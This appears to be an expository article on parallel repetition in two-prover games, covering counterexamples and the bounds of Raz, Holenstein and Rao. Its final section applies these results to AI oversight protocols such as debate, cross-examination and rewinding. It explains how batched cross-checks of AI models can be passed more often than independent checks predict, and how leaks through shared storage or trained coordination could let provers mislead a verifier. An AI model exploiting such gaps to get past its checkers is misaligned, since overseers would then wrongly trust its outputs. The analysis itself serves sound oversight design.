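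$$\sqrt{ab\cdot\tfrac{k^2}{2}} \;=\; \frac{k}{\sqrt2}\,\sqrt{ab} \;\le\; \frac{k}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{a+b}{2}.$$

Each prover has $k$ questions, so over all the pieces the numbers $a+b$ add up to at most $2k$. The provers therefore win on at most $k^2/\sqrt2$ of the $k^2$ question pairs, and

$$\mathrm{val}(G) \le \frac{1}{\sqrt2} \approx 0.71.$$

| $k = 1000$, $r = 10$ | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
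| One copy | at most 0.71 |
| Ten copies, if they were independent | at most $0.71^{10}$, about 0.03 |
| Ten copies in parallel | at least 0.25 |

### Does a suitable table exist?

So far, the argument assumes that some table has the required property. Coin tosses produce one, and the proof is a short calculation.

Pick any 1,000 lists for Alice and any 1,000 for Bob. Of the million pairs between them, about 250,000 will be compatible. By Chernoff's inequality, a standard bound on how far a large number of independent coin tosses can stray from their average, the chance that 500,000 or more are compatible is at most

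$$e^{-143{,}841}.$$

There are a great many ways to pick the lists, but fewer than $e^{126{,}340}$. The chance that at least one choice breaks the rule is no more than the sum of the chances for each choice separately, so it is below

$$e^{126{,}340}\times e^{-143{,}841} = e^{-17{,}501}.$$

The ten-copy strategy also needs at least a quarter of all $10^{60}$ pairs to be compatible. The coin tosses produce such a table at least half the time, so close to half or more of the possible tables have both properties. Nobody could write out a table this size, but the theorem only requires that such a table exists.

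The same calculation limits how long the designer can make the lists for a fixed number of questions. The number of ways to pick the lists grows roughly like $e^{2rk\ln k}$, while the chance that a given choice is bad shrinks like $e^{-ck^2}$ for some constant $c$. Their product is small only if $k$ is large enough compared with $r\ln k$. With 1,000 questions, the calculation works for lists of 11 entries but fails for lists of 12. The designer therefore needs both longer lists and more questions to defeat a verifier who plays more copies.

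### From any constant to any other

To generalize the example, let half of all pairs be compatible, and choose $k$ much larger than $r\ln k$. If fair coin tosses fill the table, barely more than half of the pairs are compatible in every choice of $k$ lists on each side. By the argument about connected pieces, one copy then has a value of at most about 0.71, while $r$ copies have a value of at least 1/2. With a million questions and lists of ten, the upper bound for one copy is 0.715. Since $r$ can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of copies brings every game with a value of at most 0.72 below 1/2.

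This leaves open whether some fixed number of copies could bring every such game from 0.72 down to 0.6. A finer count shows that none can. The square root in the bound of $1/\sqrt2$ comes from allowing for small pieces in which every pair is compatible. In a random table, smaller choices of lists can't stray that far from the average either. By Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound on coin tosses, a given choice of $a$ lists for Alice and $b$ for Bob has more than

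$$\frac{ab}{2} + \sqrt{ab}\,\sqrt{rk\ln k}$$

compatible pairs with probability at most $k^{-2rk}$. This is small enough for some table to respect the limit for every choice of lists at once, with $a$ and $b$ anywhere up to $k$. Over all the connected pieces, the products $ab$ add up to at most $k^2$, and their square roots add up to at most $k$. Adding the limits for the pieces and dividing by $k^2$ gives

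$$\mathrm{val}(G) \le \frac12 + \sqrt{\frac{r\ln k}{k}}.$$

One copy is therefore barely easier to win than $r$ copies.

| List length $r$ | Questions $k$ | Answer length, both provers | One copy: at most | $r$ copies: at least | Copies needed for an error below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^6$ | 405 bits | 0.512 | 0.5 | more than 60 |
| 100 | $10^7$ | 4,700 bits | 0.513 | 0.5 | more than 600 |
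| 1,000 | $10^8$ | 53,000 bits | 0.514 | 0.5 | more than 6,000 |

The last column follows from the provers playing the copies in groups of $r$. With $6r$ copies, they win them all with probability at least $(1/2)^6$, about 1.6%. If the copies were independent, seven would be enough in every row.

The same argument works with a biased coin. For any two constants between 0 and 1, the designer can toss a coin whose probability of "compatible" lies between them. With $k$ large enough, one copy has a value below the larger constant, and $r$ copies have a value above the smaller one. So no fixed number of copies is enough to reduce the error from the larger constant to the smaller one in every game.

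### How the logarithms arise

The construction only needs $k$ to be somewhat larger than $r\ln k$, so the designer can take $k = r^2$ when $r$ is large. The answer length is then about $4r\log r$ bits. Solving for $r$ shows that it is proportional to $\log s/\log\log s$, the number of copies in Holenstein's summary. The factor of $\log\log s$ appears because each entry in a list of $r$ questions takes $\log k$ bits to write down, and $k$ has to grow with $r$.

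Hązła and colleagues express the consequence as a limit on all possible theorems of a certain kind. Suppose someone proves that every two-prover game whose value is $1-\varepsilon$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{val}(G^n) \le \exp\big(-f(\varepsilon)\cdot g(s)\cdot n\big),$$

where $f$ depends only on the value of one copy and $g$ only on the answer size. In the games with half of all pairs compatible, the left side is still at least 1/2 when $n = r$, so $f(\varepsilon)\,g(s)\,r$ can't exceed $\ln 2$. The single-copy value stays near 1/2, so $f(\varepsilon)$ is roughly constant, and $g(s)$ can be at most proportional to $1/r$, which is $\log\log s/\log s$. Raz's theorem has this form with $g(s)$ proportional to $1/\log s$.

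The theorem and the counterexample therefore differ by a factor of $\log\log s$, ignoring constants. This factor is about 16 for the longest answers in the table, which are 53,000 bits, so Rao describes the dependence on answer length in Raz's theorem as almost optimal.

These are all free games, so the number of copies needed can grow with the length of the answers even when the questions are independent.

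### Long answers aren't enough on their own

If the number of questions stays fixed, longer answers help the provers only up to a point, at least when the questions are independent. To see why, take the smallest case, in which each prover receives an independent random bit, as in Feige's game. Suppose the designer can allow answers of any length, but the provers can't win one copy every time.

With two copies, Alice and Bob each receive one of the question pairs 00, 01, 10 or 11. Suppose a strategy wins whenever Alice has 00 or 11 and Bob has 00 or 01. The provers could then use it to win a single copy every time, which contradicts the assumption that they cannot. When Alice receives the bit $x$, she acts as if she had received $x$ in both copies. When Bob receives $y$, he acts as if he had received 0 in copy 1 and $y$ in copy 2. Both send their answers for copy 2, which win because the two-copy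 strategy wins on these questions for every $x$ and $y$.

The same contradiction follows for any other two of Bob's question pairs, because they differ in at least one copy, and 00 and 11 differ in both. So at most one of Bob's four question pairs wins against both 00 and 11. Together, Alice's pairs 00 and 11 can therefore win on at most five of their eight combinations with Bob's pairs. The same holds for 01 and 10. The provers win on at most 10 of the 16 combinations, and

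$$\mathrm{val}(G^2) \le \tfrac58$$

for every such game, however long the answers are. CHSH, whose answers are single bits, already reaches 5/8.

Feige and Verbitsky called a pattern of wins like this one a forbidden subgraph. Mittal (2025), in *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics*, gives a modern form of their result for any number of provers. If a set $W$ of question combinations for $n$ copies contains no forbidden pattern, then there is a game with value below 1 for which the provers can win all $n$ copies on every combination in $W$. This game has the same rules as the one above, with $W$ as the table of compatible lists. Each prover names a position and submits a list of $n$ questions.

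The proof that the provers can't always win one copy differs from the counting argument because $W$ need not look random. If they could always win, they would have to name the same position for every question, assuming, as Mittal does, that the possible questions are linked closely enough. The lists they submit would then form a forbidden pattern inside $W$, which contains none.

So for uniformly drawn questions, the highest value that $n$ copies can have, over all answer lengths, equals the largest fraction of question combinations that can avoid the forbidden pattern. The worst-case game may be different for each $n$. Mittal notes that a single game with infinitely many possible answers can be the worst case for every $n$ if the provers also have to name $n$ in their answers.

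Mittal credits Cai, Condon and Lipton with using this method to show that the value decays exponentially in free games. The bound depends on the questions and not on the answers, so for a fixed number of uniform, independent questions, a limited number of copies is enough to bring the error below any given level, however long the answers are. This limit does not apply to the games in the table above because they have more questions in each row.

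Hązła and colleagues left open in 2016 whether every fixed set of question pairs for two provers has such an exponential bound. For three provers, they found a set of questions without one. The verifier picks one of the three provers at random, sends that prover a 1, and sends the other two a 0. For $n$ copies, let $W$ contain the combinations of questions in which each prover receives a 1 exactly $n/3$ times. $W$ contains no forbidden pattern, and one copy of the game that Hązła and colleagues build from it has a value of at most 2/3.

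With 30 copies, the provers can win all of them about 2.7% of the time. If they played each copy independently, they would win all 30 at most about 5 times in a million. In the game built for 300 copies, they can win all 300 about 0.28% of the time. Their chance falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of copies, even though each copy has only three possible question combinations.

### Games that are already hard to win

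The gap of $\log\log s$ between Raz's theorem and the counterexample concerns games whose value stays near some constant, such as 1/2. Braverman and Garg studied games whose value $\beta$ is close to 0. They proved that if $\beta$ is small enough and at least $1/s$, then for large $n$

$$\mathrm{val}(G^n) \le \beta^{\,c\,n\log(1/\beta)/\log s}$$

for some positive constant $c$. They then changed the parameters of Feige and Verbitsky's game to show that, apart from the constant, this bound can't be improved.

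In their version, the lists have $r = k^{1/3}$ entries, and the coin comes up "compatible" with probability $k^{-1/5}$, which tends to 0 as $k$ grows. For large $k$, some table has at least half the expected number of compatible pairs overall, while every choice of $k$ lists on each side has at most a fraction $k^{-1/10}$ of its pairs compatible. The argument about connected pieces takes the square root of this fraction, so

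$$\beta = \mathrm{val}(G) \le k^{-1/20}, \qquad \mathrm{val}(G^r) \ge \tfrac12\,k^{-1/5} \ge \tfrac12\,\beta^4.$$

Apart from the factor of 1/2, winning $r$ parallel copies is no harder than winning four independent ones, even though $r$ grows without limit.

When $n = r$, the theorem's exponent is $c\,r\log(1/\beta)/\log s$. The value $\beta$ lies between two powers of $k$, so $\log(1/\beta)$ is proportional to $\log k$. The answer length, $\log s$, is proportional to $r\log k$. The factors of $r$ and $\log k$ therefore cancel, and the theorem bounds the value of $r$ copies only by a fixed power of $\beta$. In the games with constant value, $\log(1/\beta)$ doesn't grow, so the $\log k$ in the answer length doesn't cancel, which leaves a gap of $\log\log s$.

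With $k = 10^{15}$, each list has 100,000 entries, one pair of lists in a thousand is compatible, and the two answers together take about ten million bits. The finer count used for the fair coin, with 0.001 in place of 1/2, gives the provers a chance of at most 0.00106 of winning one copy. If the copies were independent, their chance of winning 100,000 of them would be less than $10^{-297{,}000}$. In parallel, they can win all 100,000 with probability at least 0.001.

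## How slow can the decay be, and which games are protected?

No fixed number of copies is enough for every two-prover game, but for any single game with a value below 1, enough copies will make the provers' chance of winning arbitrarily small. Verbitsky proved the second claim before anyone had a useful rate for games in general. His proof, as Hązła and colleagues present it, reduces the problem to one about patterns in strings.

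### Lines in the winning set

Suppose the verifier chooses among $r$ equally likely question pairs, numbered 1 to $r$. The questions for $n$ copies then form a string of $n$ numbers. With three question pairs and four copies, the string 3212 means that copy 1 has pair 3, copy 2 has pair 2, and so on.

A combinatorial line is a set of $r$ strings that come from one template with at least one wildcard. Replacing every wildcard with 1 gives the first string, replacing them all with 2 gives the second, and so on up to $r$. For $r = 3$, the template $3{\star}1{\star}$ gives the line 3111, 3212, 3313.

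If a strategy for four copies won on all three of these strings, the provers could use it to win a single copy every time. When Alice receives her real question $x$, she uses her half of pair 3 as the question for copy 1, her half of pair 1 for copy 3, and $x$ for copies 2 and 4. Bob does the same with his halves and $y$. If the verifier drew pair 2, for example, their questions form the string 3212. The strategy wins every copy on that string, so their answers for copy 2 win the real game.

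If the game has a value below 1, the strings on which a strategy wins never contain a line. Furstenberg and Katznelson proved in 1991 that, for any alphabet and any fixed fraction above zero, every set with at least that fraction of the strings contains a line once the strings are long enough (the density Hales–Jewett theorem). The provers' chance of winning $n$ copies therefore tends to 0 as $n$ grows.

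Fortnow's rule with three question pairs meets this limit exactly at two copies. The nine strings of length 2 split into three groups by their first number, and each group forms a line. A set without lines must leave out at least one string from each group, so it has at most six strings, which is the number on which Fortnow's strategy wins.

The rate is very weak because the argument uses only the number of question pairs and ignores everything else about the game. For three question pairs, Hązła and colleagues quote a bound from Polymath, an online collaboration of mathematicians, that is proportional to

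$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\log^* n}},$$

where $\log^* n$ is the number of times one has to take the base-2 logarithm, starting from $n$, to reach 1 or less. For $n = 10^{80}$, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, $\log^* n$ is 5. With more question pairs, the bounds shrink even more slowly. Mathematicians have since improved the three-letter bound considerably, according to Bhangale, Braverman and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems*.

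Better bounds on the size of sets without lines could not give exponential decay. With three letters, some sets without lines contain a fraction of about $e^{-C\sqrt{\log n}}$ of all strings, for some constant $C$, which shrinks more slowly than any power of $1/n$. These sets may not be the winning set of any two-prover strategy, but an argument that uses only lines can't rule out that they are.

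To do better, a proof has to use the fact that Alice and Bob can make up their questions in different ways, which rules out other patterns as well as lines. This works for some sets of questions, which can be described by a graph that joins each of Alice's questions to every question of Bob's that the verifier might pair with it. Verbitsky proved exponential decay when this graph is a tree, and Weissenberger when it is a cycle. Hązła and colleagues extended this to all graphs of treewidth at most two, which are close to trees, and found a graph that their method can't handle.

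In these cases, as in free games, the rate does not depend on answer length. The graph for Fortnow's rule with three question pairs is a path, which is a tree, and the graph for the triangle game is a six-edge cycle. Games with either of these question sets therefore cannot show the slow decay that Feige and Verbitsky found.

### The bounds of Raz and Holenstein

Raz gave the first explicit rate for all two-prover games, and Holenstein later improved it. For a game of value $1-\varepsilon$ with $s$ possible answer pairs, Rao states the two bounds as

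$$\text{Raz: } \left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{c\,\varepsilon^{32} n/\log s}, \qquad \text{Holenstein: } \left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{c\,\varepsilon^{2} n/\log s},$$

where $c$ is an unspecified positive constant that may differ between the two. For a game of value 1/2, $\varepsilon^{32}$ is about one in four billion, while $\varepsilon^2$ is 1/4. Since $1-\varepsilon/2$ is close to $e^{-\varepsilon/2}$ for small $\varepsilon$, Holenstein's exponent is proportional to $\varepsilon^3 n/\log s$.

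Both proofs repair the embedding argument, in which Alice and Bob play one real copy of $G$ among imaginary ones. In Holenstein's version, they first agree on a record of the questions and answers in the $m$ copies they are supposed to have won. The record also includes one question from each remaining imaginary copy, and a coin toss decides whether it is Alice's or Bob's. Each prover then fills in the missing questions alone.

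The right record can depend on both real questions, so Alice and Bob each know only an approximation of its distribution. They read the same random list of candidate records, each with a random threshold between 0 and 1. Each prover takes the first record whose probability, given that prover's own question, is above that record's threshold. If the two approximations are close, the provers usually choose the same record.

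The approximations are close if the wins and the record reveal little about the questions in the real copy. If the provers win the $m$ copies with probability $p$, conditioning on those wins costs $\log(1/p)$ bits of information, and their answers in those copies add at most $m\log s$ bits. This budget is spread over the other $n-m$ copies, so at least one of them receives no more than an average share. For that copy, $j$, Holenstein proves that

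$$\Pr[W_j \mid \text{the } m \text{ wins}] \;\le\; \mathrm{val}(G) + 15\sqrt{\frac{m\log s + \log(1/p)}{n-m}}.$$

If the provers play a million copies of Feige's game and win ten particular copies with probability $2^{-10}$, the formula implies that there is some other copy they win with probability at most 0.60, conditional on those ten wins. With only two copies and a win in one of them, the square-root term is about 30, so the formula gives no useful bound. No useful bound is possible in this case, because under Feige's strategy winning one copy guarantees winning the other.

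The proof adds copies one at a time, always choosing the one that the provers are least likely to win given their earlier wins. Each new copy multiplies the provers' chance of winning all the chosen copies by at most $1-\varepsilon/2$ as long as the square-root term stays below $\varepsilon/2$, which holds for about $\varepsilon^2 n/(3000\log s)$ copies. The bound's factor of $\varepsilon^3$ comes from multiplying the $\varepsilon^2$ in the number of copies by the $\varepsilon$ in the reduction from each copy.

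### What the general theorem guarantees for Feige's game

Holenstein also gives a version with an explicit constant:

$$\mathrm{val}(G^n) \le \left(1-\frac{(1-\mathrm{val}(G))^3}{6000}\right)^{n/\log s}.$$

Feige's game has value 1/2 and nine possible answer pairs, so the base is $1-1/48{,}000$ and $\log s$ is about 3.17. In the table below, the second column gives the number of copies the verifier actually needs, and the fourth gives the number needed for the theorem to guarantee the same result.

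| Target for the provers' chance | Copies really needed | If copies were independent | Holenstein's theorem | Holenstein's refined theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 3 | 2 | about 105,000 | about 33,000 |
| Below one in a thousand | 20 | 10 | about 1.05 million | about 332,000 |
| Below one in a million | 40 | 20 | about 2.1 million | about 663,000 |

Holenstein did not try to make the constant 6000 as small as possible, and a more careful proof would reduce these numbers. Much of the loss comes from the proof using only a tiny share of the copies, about 55 out of 2.1 million for Feige's game.

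The explicit formula is also weak for games that are hard to win, because its base is never below $1-1/6000$, even if the value of one copy is almost 0. *Parallel Repetition From Fortification* points out the same weakness in Raz's theorem. Braverman and Garg's bound for games of small value removes this weakness.

The last column of the table comes from a refinement that replaces $s$ with $t$, a measure of the acceptance rule's complexity. For fixed questions, the rule can be written as a sum of products $f(a)\,g(b)$, where $f$ depends only on Alice's answer, $g$ depends only on Bob's, and both lie between 0 and 1. The number of products needed in the worst case is $t$. In Feige's game, only two answer pairs win for given questions: Alice passes and Bob names $x$, or Bob passes and Alice names $y$. Two products are therefore enough, so $\log t = 1$ and the required number of copies falls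 by about two thirds.

If one product is enough, the verifier can judge each prover's answer separately once the questions are known. Holenstein's bound then becomes

$$\mathrm{val}(G^n) \le \left(1-\frac{(1-\mathrm{val}(G))^2}{6000}\right)^n,$$

with no answer length and a square in place of the cube. The game in which the second prover has to name the first prover's random bit is of this kind, since the verifier only has to compare one answer with one question.

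### Rules that allow only one reply

Rao removed the answer length for a much more useful class, the projection games. If such a game has value at most $1-\varepsilon$, then for some universal constant $c > 0$

$$\mathrm{val}(G^n) \le \left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{c\,\varepsilon n}.$$

The number of copies the verifier needs therefore depends only on $\varepsilon$ and the target error, so no family of projection games can behave like the Feige–Verbitsky games.

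In a projection game, once the questions are fixed, one prover's answer leaves the other at most one acceptable reply. The Feige–Verbitsky rule allows far more. In the example with three-digit questions and lists of ten, Alice can send $10^{27}$ lists for a given question and position, and about a quarter of them are compatible with Bob's list. Bob's answer therefore leaves her about $2.5\times10^{26}$ acceptable replies, and her answer leaves him about as many.

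The ten-copy strategy depends on this freedom. If each of the $10^{30}$ lists had only one partner, the provers' two random lists would match with probability $10^{-30}$ instead of $1/4$.

Rao's proof uses a general form of this observation. Suppose two provers choose their answers independently, each answer has one partner, and the answers match with probability $\gamma$. Then at least 99% of the matches come from a set of at most $100/\gamma$ answers. If the provers match a quarter of the time, the set has at most 400 answers, however long the answers are. The answers in the won copies then reveal far less than $m\log s$ bits, so the bound does not depend on the answer length.

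Rao's theorem on projection games covers Feige's game. For given questions, a pass or a correct guess wins with exactly one answer from the other player, and a wrong guess wins with none. The usual definition of a projection game requires every answer to have a winning partner, but Rao's allows an answer to have none.

Even so, the value of Feige's game stays at 1/2 when a second copy is added. With $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and two copies, Rao's bound is $(3/4)^c$, which is consistent with that value as long as $c$ is no larger than about 2.4. CHSH meets the stricter definition, since each answer has exactly one partner for every pair of questions, yet its two-copy value is 5/8 rather than 9/16. A projection rule limits how much the provers can gain over many copies, but they can still gain when there are only two.

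Rao's improvement matters for the Unique Games Conjecture. In a unique game, for each pair of questions, each answer from one prover is accepted with exactly one answer from the other. Subhash Khot conjectured that, with long enough answers, it is NP-hard to distinguish unique games of value close to 1 from those of value close to 0. A natural way to prove this is to show hardness for a small gap, between values $1-\delta$ and $1-\varepsilon$, and then widen the gap by parallel repetition.

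With Holenstein's bound, repetition widens the gap only if $\delta$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon^3/\log s$, and Rao notes that a known algorithm already distinguishes such games quickly. Rao's bound avoids this problem and implies that the full conjecture follows from hardness for a gap between $1-\varepsilon^2$ and $1-\varepsilon f(1/\varepsilon)$, where $f$ is any function that grows without limit, however slowly.

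### The best bounds at the end of 2026

For small $\varepsilon$, Rao's exponent is proportional to $\varepsilon^2 n$. Raz's odd cycle game, whose smallest case is the triangle game, shows that neither Rao's theorem nor any theorem for all games can improve on $\varepsilon^2$. Holenstein's theorem, which covers all games, has $\varepsilon^3$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the difference between the two powers changes the number of copies needed to guarantee a given value by a factor of 100.

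Nobody has closed this gap. Holenstein did not know whether the cube could be improved, but showed that choosing copies one at a time using the inequality above can't give a better power. In *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (November 2026), Suruga still described Holenstein's bound as the best known.

| Provers and games | Exponent, apart from constants | Source |
|---|---|---|
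| Ordinary provers, all games | $\varepsilon^3 n/\log s$ | Holenstein |
| Ordinary provers, projection games | $\varepsilon^2 n$ | Rao |
| Entangled provers, all games | $\varepsilon^{13} n/\log s$ | OpenAI |
| Entangled provers, all games | $\varepsilon^3 n/\log s$ | Song; Jain |

In the last two rows, $1-\varepsilon$ is the entangled value of one copy.

Suruga extends the theorem in a different direction, by letting the provers exchange messages after they see their questions. A simple argument covers short conversations. If provers who exchange $k$ bits win with probability $P$, then silent provers can guess the conversation from shared random bits and win with probability at least $2^{-k}P$. For an even number $n$ of copies of Feige's game, silent provers win with probability at most $2^{-n/2}$, so

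$$P \le 2^{\,k-n/2}.$$

The provers' chance of winning therefore still decays exponentially if they exchange, say, 0.4 bits per copy. With one bit per copy they can win every time, because Alice can send Bob all her questions and then pass in every copy.

Suruga proves that a game has an exact communication threshold whenever every question pair has some winning answers. This threshold is the least information that the provers must reveal to each other, on average, to win one copy without error. In Feige's game, it lies between half a bit and one bit. Below the threshold, the chance of winning every copy decays exponentially, and with no communication the rate is Holenstein's.

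Bhangale and colleagues found a new kind of proof in 2025. Most proofs since Raz's count how many bits of information a win reveals. Theirs instead uses theorems about the structure that functions must have if they are correlated with one another. It covers every two-prover game with value below 1, but for large $n$ it guarantees only

$$\mathrm{val}(G^n) \le \frac{1}{\log\log\cdots\log n},$$

with a fixed number of logarithms. For two provers, this is far weaker than what Raz had already proved.

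The new method is more useful for three or more provers, where Verbitsky's theorem is still the only bound that covers every game. In one example, the verifier picks a clause from a random logical formula with $d$ variables and asks each of three provers for the value of one of the clause's three variables. Earlier theorems gave a useful rate only if the formula had somewhat more than $d^{1.5}$ clauses, but the theorem of Bhangale and colleagues needs only somewhat more than $d\log d$.

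For entangled provers, the exponential bounds of 2026 depend on the answer length for the same reason as Holenstein's. In Jain's proof, the budget is again $\log(1/p)$ for the wins plus at most $\log s$ for the answers in each copy already checked. Two factors of $\varepsilon$ again come from the number of copies the proof can use, and one from the gain in each. Jain also bounds the probability that entangled provers win a much larger share of the copies than they can win on average, as Rao had done for ordinary provers.

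*Exponential parallel repetition for entangled games*, a proof on Anthropic's website, instead starts from a modified game in which the verifier sometimes replaces a prover's question with a blank and then accepts automatically. Bavarian, Vidick and Yuen had already proved exponential decay for games of this kind. The new proof turns any strategy for the original repeated game into a family of strategies for the modified one, then uses complex analysis to transfer the bound to the original game. Its constants depend on the game, and the decay rate it takes from the earlier theorem is again divided by the answer length.

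The Feige–Verbitsky games don't directly show that bounds for entangled provers must depend on the answer length. The proof that one copy of these games is hard to win assumes that each prover's answer is a function of its question, which need not be true when the provers share entanglement.

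## What do the counterexamples say about cross-checking AI systems in batches?

Some researchers use the multi-prover model in work on scalable oversight, the problem of checking the output of an AI system that is more capable than its checkers. A developer can use one AI model as both provers by running it twice, keeping the runs apart and comparing their answers. Putting many such comparisons into a single pair of prompts is parallel repetition, and multiplying the pass rates of the single checks can overstate the strength of the evidence from the whole batch.

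### How oversight research uses separated provers

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as an oversight method in 2018. Two AI models defend opposing answers, and a weaker judge, such as a person, picks the winner. A dishonest debater can use an ambiguous word in one sense to defend one step of an argument and in another sense to defend the next.

Cross-examination is a remedy for this. The opponent asks copies of the debater what the word means. These copies can't communicate with each other and haven't seen the later part of the debate. If they disagree, the judge sees the inconsistency. If they agree, the debater has committed to one meaning. In an idealised model, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems that have two-prover proofs.

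Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train neural networks to act as provers and verifiers. In one of their protocols, two provers can agree on a strategy and share a random signal beforehand, but can't communicate during questioning. In one test, the verifier decided whether a Python program met its written specification. The provers were GPT-4o and the verifier was the smaller GPT-4o mini. The two-prover protocol and a similar one with a single prover both improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. On a simpler task, comparing small graphs, the single-prover protocol worked well but the two-prover one brought no improvement, partly because it was harder to learn.

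Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate needs two equally able models, one of which must be truthful. They instead give four protocols with a single prover, two of which are secure even if the prover has unlimited computing power. Batches are harmless for those two, because the power rule is exact for a single prover.

### Restoring a model before each question

A verifier who controls the machine a model runs on can also use one model as several provers. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the verifier saves a snapshot of the model's state and can restore it before each question, so the model answers each question without having seen the others. Any multi-prover proof can run this way with the same error, since the verifier can put each prover's questions to the model separately.

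Two provers can imitate a restorable model, but less efficiently. The verifier uses the cross-check from the early two-prover proofs, putting all $q$ questions to the first prover and one of them, chosen at random, to the second. If the original proof has error $e$, the two-prover version has error at most

$$1-\frac{1-e}{q}.$$

This is high because a first prover who departs from the second's answers may be caught only one time in $q$.

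Suppose the original proof has an error of 1/3 and 100 questions, which the verifier can choose in advance. The two-prover version then has an error of up to 99.3%. The table shows how many repetitions guarantee an error below 1%.

| How the verifier repeats the proof | Repetitions for a guaranteed error below 1% |
|---|---|
| Restore one model before each question | 5 |
| Question two provers, one repetition at a time | 689 |
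| Question two provers, all repetitions at once | more than 85,000 |

The last row uses Rao's theorem for projection games, which applies because each answer from the first prover leaves the second only one acceptable reply. The number of repetitions actually needed may be far lower. Guan and colleagues avoid the issue by running their proof sequentially and restoring the model to its initial state before each run. They don't count the work of saving and restoring, although restoring a real model means copying its state each time.

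### Which assumptions carry over

The counterexamples assume that the provers can't communicate. AI models are easier to separate than people, but the separation has to be complete. Guan and colleagues warn that their guarantee fails if the model can use external storage that the verifier doesn't restore. Such a leak can do more damage than batching. In the triangle game, a second prover who knew the first prover's question and answer could always give a winning reply, so the false claim would pass every time instead of five times in six.

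The provers must also have a strategy before the questions arrive. Two instances of the same model come close to this, because the same weights determine how both respond. Randomness in the model's word choice doesn't affect the bound, because randomness never raises the value of a game.

The verifier controls whether the provers see the whole batch before answering. A model that receives 20 questions in one prompt reads all of them before it answers any.

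The final assumption is that the verifier accepts only if every check passes. An evaluator who reports the average pass rate avoids the problem, because batching can't raise the provers' best chance of passing any single check. But raising the limit for one check to the power $n$ gives far too low a figure for the chance of passing every check in a batch like Feige's game.

This mistake can arise only when the provers defend a false claim in more than one check. Suppose a model submits ten programs, one of which has a bug, and the verifier checks each one once. The batch passes only if the buggy program passes its check, and batching doesn't make that more likely. Multiplying pass probabilities becomes unsafe when the verifier repeats checks on the same false claim, or when the goal is to estimate how likely several false claims are to all pass.

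### A worst case rather than a forecast

Even if every assumption holds, the value of a repeated game is only the best that any pair of provers could do, and real models may never find a strategy that achieves it. A real check may also resemble the game in which one prover guesses the other's random bit, where the probabilities multiply exactly. The counterexamples therefore show that multiplying the probabilities needs a justification, but a developer can't use them to predict how far a particular batch of checks will depart from the product. Hammond and Adam-Day similarly warn, about their own protocols, that the strong guarantees of complexity theory don't carry over to machine-learning systems.

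Training could bring models closer to the worst case. Hammond and Adam-Day note that training in games like theirs means, at least partially, teaching a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier. If the developer rewards the provers only when a whole batch passes, training pushes their success rate towards the value of the repeated game, which the counterexamples show can be unexpectedly high. Rewarding each check separately removes this particular pressure, because coordinating answers across checks can't raise the best average score.

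Checks can also fail together for reasons unrelated to batching. Suppose that half of all false claims are subtle and pass each check 90% of the time, while the other half are crude and pass 10% of the time. The average pass rate is 50%, so multiplying would give a false claim about a 0.1% chance of passing ten checks. The true figure is 17%, even if every check has its own fresh context, because a subtle claim passes all ten 35% of the time. A guarantee has to start from the pass rate of the false claim that is hardest to catch, which is what soundness error measures. A measured average can be much lower.

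One measurement by Hammond and Adam-Day detects this kind of clustering. They ran their trained systems ten times on each test problem and counted the problems on which the verifier was wrong every time. A verifier that was wrong 30% of the time, independently on every run, would fail all ten runs on about six problems in a million. Even a measured share of 1% would clearly show that errors cluster on particular problems. The two-prover protocol did best on this measure in the main comparison.

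### Designing the checks

The safest arrangement is to give both instances a fresh context for every question. This is the same as using a new pair of provers for each copy, so the verifier can multiply the limits for single checks. The checks can still run at the same time.

Asking the questions in sequence is equally safe and needs only one continuing conversation with each instance. The verifier must wait for both instances to answer before giving either one its next question, and must draw each round's questions independently of earlier rounds. If a later question follows up on an earlier answer, the verifier can no longer simply multiply the winning probabilities of the rounds.

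Some batches are safe because the model has already fixed its answers. Chen and colleagues consider computations that rely on many human judgments but are robust, meaning that the result stays the same if a small fraction of those judgments are wrong. A false result therefore requires many wrong answers from the model. If more than 5% of the answers are wrong, and the verifier picks $t$ of them at random to compare with real human judgments, the chance of missing every error is at most about $0.95^t$. This is below 1% for 90 spot checks, and the verifier can make them all at once. The model must fix its answers before the sample is revealed, because a model with access to the sample could put its errors elsewhere. Guan and colleagues ensure this by having the model fix all its answers first, then restoring it to that point whenever they need to read one.

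If the verifier has to send all its questions together, short answers help, because the general bounds weaken as answers get longer. With one-bit answers, Holenstein's explicit formula guarantees that about 440,000 parallel copies will reduce the value of a check from 1/2 to 1%. If each instance can reply with 1,000 eight-bit characters, the same guarantee takes about 3.5 billion copies. When the copies run in fresh contexts, seven are enough in both cases. Short answers therefore improve the guarantee but don't make it practical, so they can't replace separating the questions. The dependence on length disappears if the rule accepts only one reply to each answer, as when the verifier compares two provers' answers to the same question.

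Developers should also report how often checks fail together. If two checks each miss 10% of false claims, the share that both miss could be anywhere from zero to 10%, and would be 1% if the checks were independent. Knowing this share for every pair of checks isn't enough to work it out for larger batches. For example, three checks can each miss half of all false claims, and any two can both miss a quarter, as if they were independent. Yet all three can also miss a quarter, when independent checks would all miss only an eighth. A fuller report would give the number of false claims that passed no checks, one check, two checks and so on.

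The experiments in these papers don't measure how batching changes the joint pass rate. The verifier trained by Hammond and Adam-Day judges one program at a time, and Guan and colleagues tested their method on a handwritten-digit classifier and a hash function, not on language models. A developer could measure the effect by running the same checks on known false claims twice, once in batches and once in fresh contexts. If two checks each miss 5% of false claims, both would miss about 2 or 3 of 1,000 false claims if their errors were independent, and 50 if their errors overlapped completely. A test with 1,000 claims could reveal a large effect in the models and checks tested, but it couldn't confirm a joint error rate of one in a million.
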